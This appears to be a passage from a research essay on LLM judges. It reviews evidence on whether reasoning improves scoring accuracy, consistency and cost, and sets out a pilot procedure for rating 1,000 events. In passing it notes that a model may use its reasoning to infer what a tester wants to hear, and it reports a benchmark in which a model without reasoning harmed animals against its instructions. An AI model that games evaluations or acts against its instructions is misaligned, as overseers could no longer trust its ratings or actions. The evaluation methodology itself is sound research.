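LLM judges are the best-tested case, because researchers have large collections of answers labeled to show which is better. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used one of these collections, RewardBench, to test three small Qwen 3 models with reasoning mode off and on. Each model chose the better of two answers to a prompt, and it judged every pair in both orders. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

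| Kind of prompt | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Computation with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.5 times as much |
| Chat with a subtle difference | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 1.5 times |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5 times |

Reasoning made almost no difference for ordinary chat but a very large difference for mathematics and code. On the subtle chat comparisons, the reasoning judge alone was right in 22.5% of cases, and the quick judge alone was right in 4.0%.

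Repeating the quick judgement was a poor substitute for reasoning. Combining several quick judgements tripled the computation and raised average accuracy by less than one point. Repetition removes random error, so most of the quick judge's mistakes were probably systematic.

Clear criteria sometimes worked better than reasoning. On safety prompts, a rubric that described a proper refusal and penalized needless refusals raised the quick judge's accuracy to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for reasoning without a rubric. Adding the rubric increased computation by only about a quarter.

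A judge also needs some basic ability before reasoning can help. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50%, no better than guessing, on safety and on the subtle comparisons, with or without reasoning.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and to three collections of prompts. Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion model. The gains were again largest in mathematics and coding, and were small for safety and knowledge questions, where reasoning sometimes made the judge worse.

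Two of their examples show how this happens. One problem required counting the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. There are 8, because seven of the numbers are multiples of 7 and one of them, 49, contributes an extra factor. The non-reasoning judge preferred an answer that had miscounted 49, because the answer's explanation was more detailed. The reasoning judge worked out the count and chose correctly. The other question was about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The non-reasoning judge chose correctly, but the reasoning judge considered side issues and chose the wrong answer.

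The non-reasoning judges in this study still wrote a short explanation before their verdict, so the figures compare brief reasoning with long reasoning. The gain from long reasoning over a verdict with no explanation could be larger or smaller.

### Numerical grades

Choosing the better of two answers is quite different from rating an event, so studies of numerical grades are more relevant. In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) had models rate translations and summaries, then measured how well those ratings correlated with human ratings.

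The most controlled evidence comes from running o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. For English-to-German translations, the correlation between its scores and human ratings rose from 0.47 at low effort to 0.52 at medium and 0.58 at high. For Chinese-to-English, it rose from 0.49 to 0.57. For summaries, effort made almost no difference, with an average correlation of 0.34 at low and high effort and 0.33 at medium.

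DeepSeek-R1 seemed to show the opposite. This reasoning model's scores mostly matched people's scores less closely than those of DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason before it replies. For English-to-German translations, the correlation with people's scores was 0.36 for R1 and 0.49 for V3. For summaries, the average was 0.35 for R1 and 0.40 for V3. But R1 was much better at judging whether a summary was consistent with its source (0.57 against 0.33), which involves checking one text against another.

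R1 is a version of V3 with extra training, which may have changed its ratings as well as its habit of reasoning. The translation prompt for every model also included an instruction to identify errors before scoring, so even V3 wrote some analysis before it scored translations.

*Rethinking LLM Judges* tested different ways of having a language model grade solutions to competition mathematics problems, and compared the results with human grades. When the model reasoned freely, its grades often became less consistent, and their agreement with the human grades didn't change significantly. When the prompt structured the reasoning, agreement recovered and was often better than with no reasoning. This pattern was strongest in models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1.

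In the most reliable method, the judge compared the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. This method ranked among the top three for all five models and first for three of them. More elaborate pipelines, including debates between models, consistently did worse than simpler methods.

*Mixture of Graders* tested 13 grading strategies and found that the best one for a particular problem differed from the best overall strategy 76% of the time. This is weak evidence that the best strategy depends on the problem, because if all 13 were equally good, chance alone would produce a figure of 92% (12 out of 13). Better evidence comes from a small model trained to choose a strategy using the problem and its reference answer, which reduced the squared grading error by up to 27.8%.

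### Whether reasoning makes judges more consistent

Researchers can test consistency without any labels. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 13 judges 650 questions with six answers each. For every question, each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, for a total of 19,500 judgements per judge. A pair counted as inconsistent if swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's preference.

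In the main experiment, the judge had to explain its view before giving a verdict. A second run used nearly the same prompt but forbade any explanation. The "easy" answers came from six models of very different ability, and the "hard" ones from a single model. The table shows the share of inconsistent pairs for some of the judges.

| Judge | Easy pairs, with → without explanation | Hard pairs, with → without explanation |
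|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 | 14.7% → 16.6% | 41.3% → 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% → 36.4% | 57.3% → 62.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2% → 18.0% | 41.3% → 64.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% → 15.2% | 50.2% → 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.7% → 12.9% | 46.7% → 34.9% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% → 15.2% | 43.6% → 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% → 8.2% | 25.0% → 24.4% |

Without explanations, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy pairs and 7 on hard ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need explanations on hard pairs, while the strongest stay about as consistent or improve without them. The averages and the results for Llama and Gemini fit this, but the pattern has exceptions. GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, improved a lot without explanations. Qwen3 4B barely changed on hard pairs, while the larger Qwen3 30B became far less consistent.

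Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 can reason before their visible reply, so forbidding an explanation in the test probably didn't stop them from reasoning. The test would also count a judge that declared every pair a tie as perfectly consistent, so a prompt that produces more ties can raise measured consistency without improving the judgement.

Jayarao and colleagues found a clearer benefit from reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same verdict whichever order the two answers appeared in 83.4% of the time with reasoning off and 91.3% with it on. Reasoning also helped when the researchers padded the worse answer with extra words, raising consistency from 73.9% to 83.5%.

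### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. Reasoning helps most when the judge has to check something, such as a calculation, a program or a summary against its source. It helps little when the better answer is obvious, and it can make the judgment worse when there is nothing to check and the judge starts looking for things to consider.

Written reasoning may help less when the judge is very small, because it may reason badly, or when it is larger, because its immediate score is often already right. Zhang and colleagues found less room for improvement in larger judges. Both Qwen studies used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so their large gains don't reliably predict the gains for frontier models.

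The scoring method can reverse the result. Jayarao and Zhang counted one verdict per reply, which discards any uncertainty in the quick judgment. When Wang and colleagues took the mean of the score distribution, judges without reasoning usually did better than judges with reasoning. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found that averaging several sampled scores beat taking the single most likely one, and that reasoning added little once the prompt contained detailed criteria.

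*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that reasoning made ratings more stable across changes to the prompt, even when the instructions were already detailed. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns agreement with people.

Estimates of how much computation reasoning adds depend on what researchers count. Jayarao and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter model used 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation with reasoning. They counted all the computation, including reading the prompt, which takes the same amount in both modes. Zhang and colleagues counted only the tokens the model wrote, and found about 6 times as many with reasoning for the same model and 19 times as many for the smallest of their three. Providers usually charge for both prompt and written tokens, but more for written ones, so the increase in the bill generally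 falls between these estimates.

### Using reasoning only where it helps

If reasoning helps with only some items, an evaluation can use it selectively. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from a question and its two answers, whether reasoning was worth using within a fixed compute budget. On material similar to the network's training data, selective reasoning matched and often exceeded the accuracy of constant reasoning with about half the computation.

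The method also worked with two Llama-based judges. The non-reasoning judge was right 67.3% of the time, while the reasoning judge was right 79.9% of the time but wrote about four times as much. Switching between them selectively gave 80.4% accuracy with about two and a half times as much text as the non-reasoning judge. Switching at random gave 75.0% and used slightly more text than selective switching.

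Asking the model whether it needs to reason is much simpler, but it did not work. The Qwen models answered yes more than 99% of the time, so the result was the same as always reasoning.

Extra computation can also be used to run more judges. Feng and colleagues combined the verdicts of three models and found up to 13% fewer inconsistent pairs than with the best of the three alone. Debates were riskier. When copies of one small model debated each other, inconsistency on easy pairs more than doubled, partly because a confident but false first claim swayed the rest, an effect similar to anchoring on the first answer.

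Even three judges may not be enough for grades that matter a great deal. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the mathematics platform MathArena replaced its single judge with three. When the three scores were within one point of each other on a seven-point scale, the platform used the lowest, because LLM judges tend to be too generous. People then checked every solution.

### How far this applies to events

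The practical lessons about cost, repetition and scoring apply directly to event ratings, but the gains in accuracy apply less well. A judge can search complete answers for mistakes, while a short description of the library closure may contain nothing to check, and ratings of how good or acceptable the closure is have no correct labels.

Most of the evidence also comes from choices between two texts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) notes that research on judges' biases has mostly studied such choices rather than single numerical ratings. This matters because a judge's ratings and choices often conflict. Feng and colleagues had each judge score the answers one at a time, then checked whether it preferred the higher-scoring answer in a direct comparison. GPT-5 Chat, the most consistent judge on this test, preferred the higher-scoring answer in 77.7% of easy pairs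 but only 41.5% of hard ones. Forbidding explanations lowered the agreement between scores and choices for 9 of the 13 judges on easy pairs and raised it for 9 of the 13 on hard pairs.

Quick scores may be good enough for coarse sorting but too crude for fine distinctions. *RefGrader* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading mathematical proofs in one step, reliably flagged wrong proofs but struggled to award partial credit. By analogy, an immediate score may reliably distinguish a library closure from a library fire, but not a one-year closure from a fourteen-month one.

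The type of rating probably matters too. Using visitor numbers to rate how good the closure is resembles mathematics, where reasoning helped a great deal. Rating whether the council acted acceptably is more like judging safety, where stating the criteria helped more than reasoning did. These are only analogies, and a pilot on the actual events is much better evidence.

### Which score represents the model

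Suppose the immediate score for the closure is 35, the reasoned score is 48, and enough repeats rule out noise as the cause of the difference. The difference alone doesn't show that either score is the model's real rating.

One argument for the immediate score is that fewer things affect it. The experimenter can read it from a single distribution, whereas a reasoned score also depends on which arguments the model happens to write and how the prompt asked for them. The model may also use its reasoning to work out what a tester wants to hear. The immediate score therefore seems the cleaner measure of which way a model leans before it reasons, for example when comparing two training methods.

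But a score produced in fewer steps can still reflect something other than the model's view of what it is rating. Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of answering "no" in Huang's study is a real disposition, but it is weak evidence of how the model views any act.

The opposing argument is that people mostly want to know what a model will do, and a deployed model will usually reason before a consequential decision. *HarvestBench* shows that a quick test could badly mislead them. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 killed nearly all the animals despite the moral instruction, but with reasoning it spared nearly all of them.

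This argument also has a gap, because reasoning about a survey question is different from reasoning in the middle of a task. The kidney study showed that even a reasoned rating can poorly predict a reasoned decision. Many deployed systems also don't reason, including some that filter or rank thousands of items an hour.

The relevant score depends on how the model will be used, and neither is the real one in every case. If a news site will use the model to rank headlines with a bare number, the relevant score is the 35, even if the 48 is better argued. If the council will ask an assistant to think through the closure and advise on it, the 48 is more relevant. When the stakes justify the effort, the experimenter can choose between the scores by giving the model a realistic version of the task and checking which one better predicts what it does. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the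 written reasons produced the reasoned score or only justified it.

### Choosing a score for 1,000 events

The choice comes down to a short procedure:

1. Describe the use the evaluation is meant to predict, including whether the model will reason and in what format it will reply.
2. Decide how large a shift would matter for that use.
3. Collect both scores for a sample of the events.
4. Compare the shift with the noise floor. If the shift is too small to matter, use immediate scores for the rest. If it is large, use the score that matches the deployment, or both if the deployment is mixed or unknown.

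Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 events to rate from 0 to 100 and draws 100 of them at random for a pilot. The prompt is 300 tokens long, a bare number takes 5 tokens and a paragraph with a number takes 400. The provider charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written. (These prices are invented, but the calculation is the same for any others.) An immediate score then costs

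(300 × $2 + 5 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.00065

and a reasoned score costs

(300 × $2 + 400 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.0046

or about seven times as much. The experimenter writes two versions of the question, one with a high number meaning "good" and one with a high number meaning "bad", and asks each five times. After reversing the second scale, this gives an average of ten replies per event. The pilot collects two such averages in each condition to measure the noise floor.

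| Part of the evaluation | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, immediate (100 events × 20 replies) | 2,000 | $1.30 |
| Pilot, reasoned (100 events × 20 replies) | 2,000 | $9.20 |
| Other 900 events, immediate (10 replies each) | 9,000 | $5.85 |
| Other 900 events, reasoned (10 replies each) | 9,000 | $41.40 |

Including the pilot, the evaluation costs $16.35 if the other 900 events get immediate scores, $51.90 if they get reasoned scores and $57.75 if they get both. At these prices, an experimenter testing one model may as well collect both.

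The cost difference between immediate and reasoned scores grows with longer reasoning and more models. Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639 reasoning tokens per reply in Madur's study. At that length, reasoned scores for the other 900 events would cost about $243 per model, or nearly $4,900 for 20 models, compared with $117 for immediate scores.

Suppose the experimenter has decided that a mean shift under 3 points wouldn't matter. In the pilot, the two immediate averages for an event differ by 2.9 points on average, and the two reasoned averages by 3.6. An immediate and a reasoned average differ by 3.5 on average, which is about what noise alone would produce. The mean shift is +0.4, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +1.3. The whole interval is within the 3-point limit, so immediate scores are good enough for the rest of the evaluation, even if the deployed model will reason.

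The interval is essential because a shift of +0.4 with an interval from −6 to +7 would also be statistically insignificant, but that result would mean only that the pilot was too small.

A different model might have a mean shift of +6 points, with an interval from +4.4 to +7.6 and a mean absolute shift of about 8. The choice of score then depends on how the model will be used. If the deployed model will reason, the experimenter should collect reasoned scores.

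Adding 6 points to every immediate score would take less computation than generating reasoned scores, but it would correct only the average. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 8 points and noise alone has a standard deviation of 4, the real shifts still vary between events with a standard deviation of √(8² − 4²), or about 7 points. Adding a constant may be acceptable for comparing the averages of large groups of events, but not for rating a particular event.

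A small mean shift can also hide a large effect on one kind of event. If ten of the 100 pilot events involve a calculation and their scores rise by 25 points, while the others don't change, the mean shift is only +2.5. The experimenter should look at each kind of event separately, and could use reasoned scores only for those with calculations. Rare kinds should be sampled deliberately, because a random pilot can miss them. If ten of the 1,000 events involve a calculation, a random pilot of 100 has about a 35% chance of including none of them.

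### What to disclose

Readers can't tell from a number alone whether a model reasoned before giving it. A published evaluation should therefore state:

- the use it is meant to predict, and whether the model will reason in that use;
- the exact prompts, including the order of the score and the reasons in the reply;
- the model version, the dates, the temperature and the reasoning setting, with the number of reasoning tokens the model actually wrote;
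- the number of replies per event, and whether the score is a single reply, a most likely value or a mean;
- the noise floor in each condition and, if there was a pilot, the shift with its interval and how the experimenter chose the events;
- the number of refusals and unreadable replies in each condition, and what the program did with them.

The last item can change a result more than it seems. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats unreadable replies, the fallback rules for handling them and any intermediate verdicts as part of a judge's reliability. In Jayarao and colleagues' study, the smallest Qwen model failed to give its verdict in the required form for 7.5% of the mathematics and code prompts with reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Suppose a program records a 50 whenever it can't read a reply, and the readable scores average 30 in both conditions. The immediate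 average would then be 31.5 and the reasoned average 32.8, a difference of 1.3 points that comes entirely from the fallback rule.
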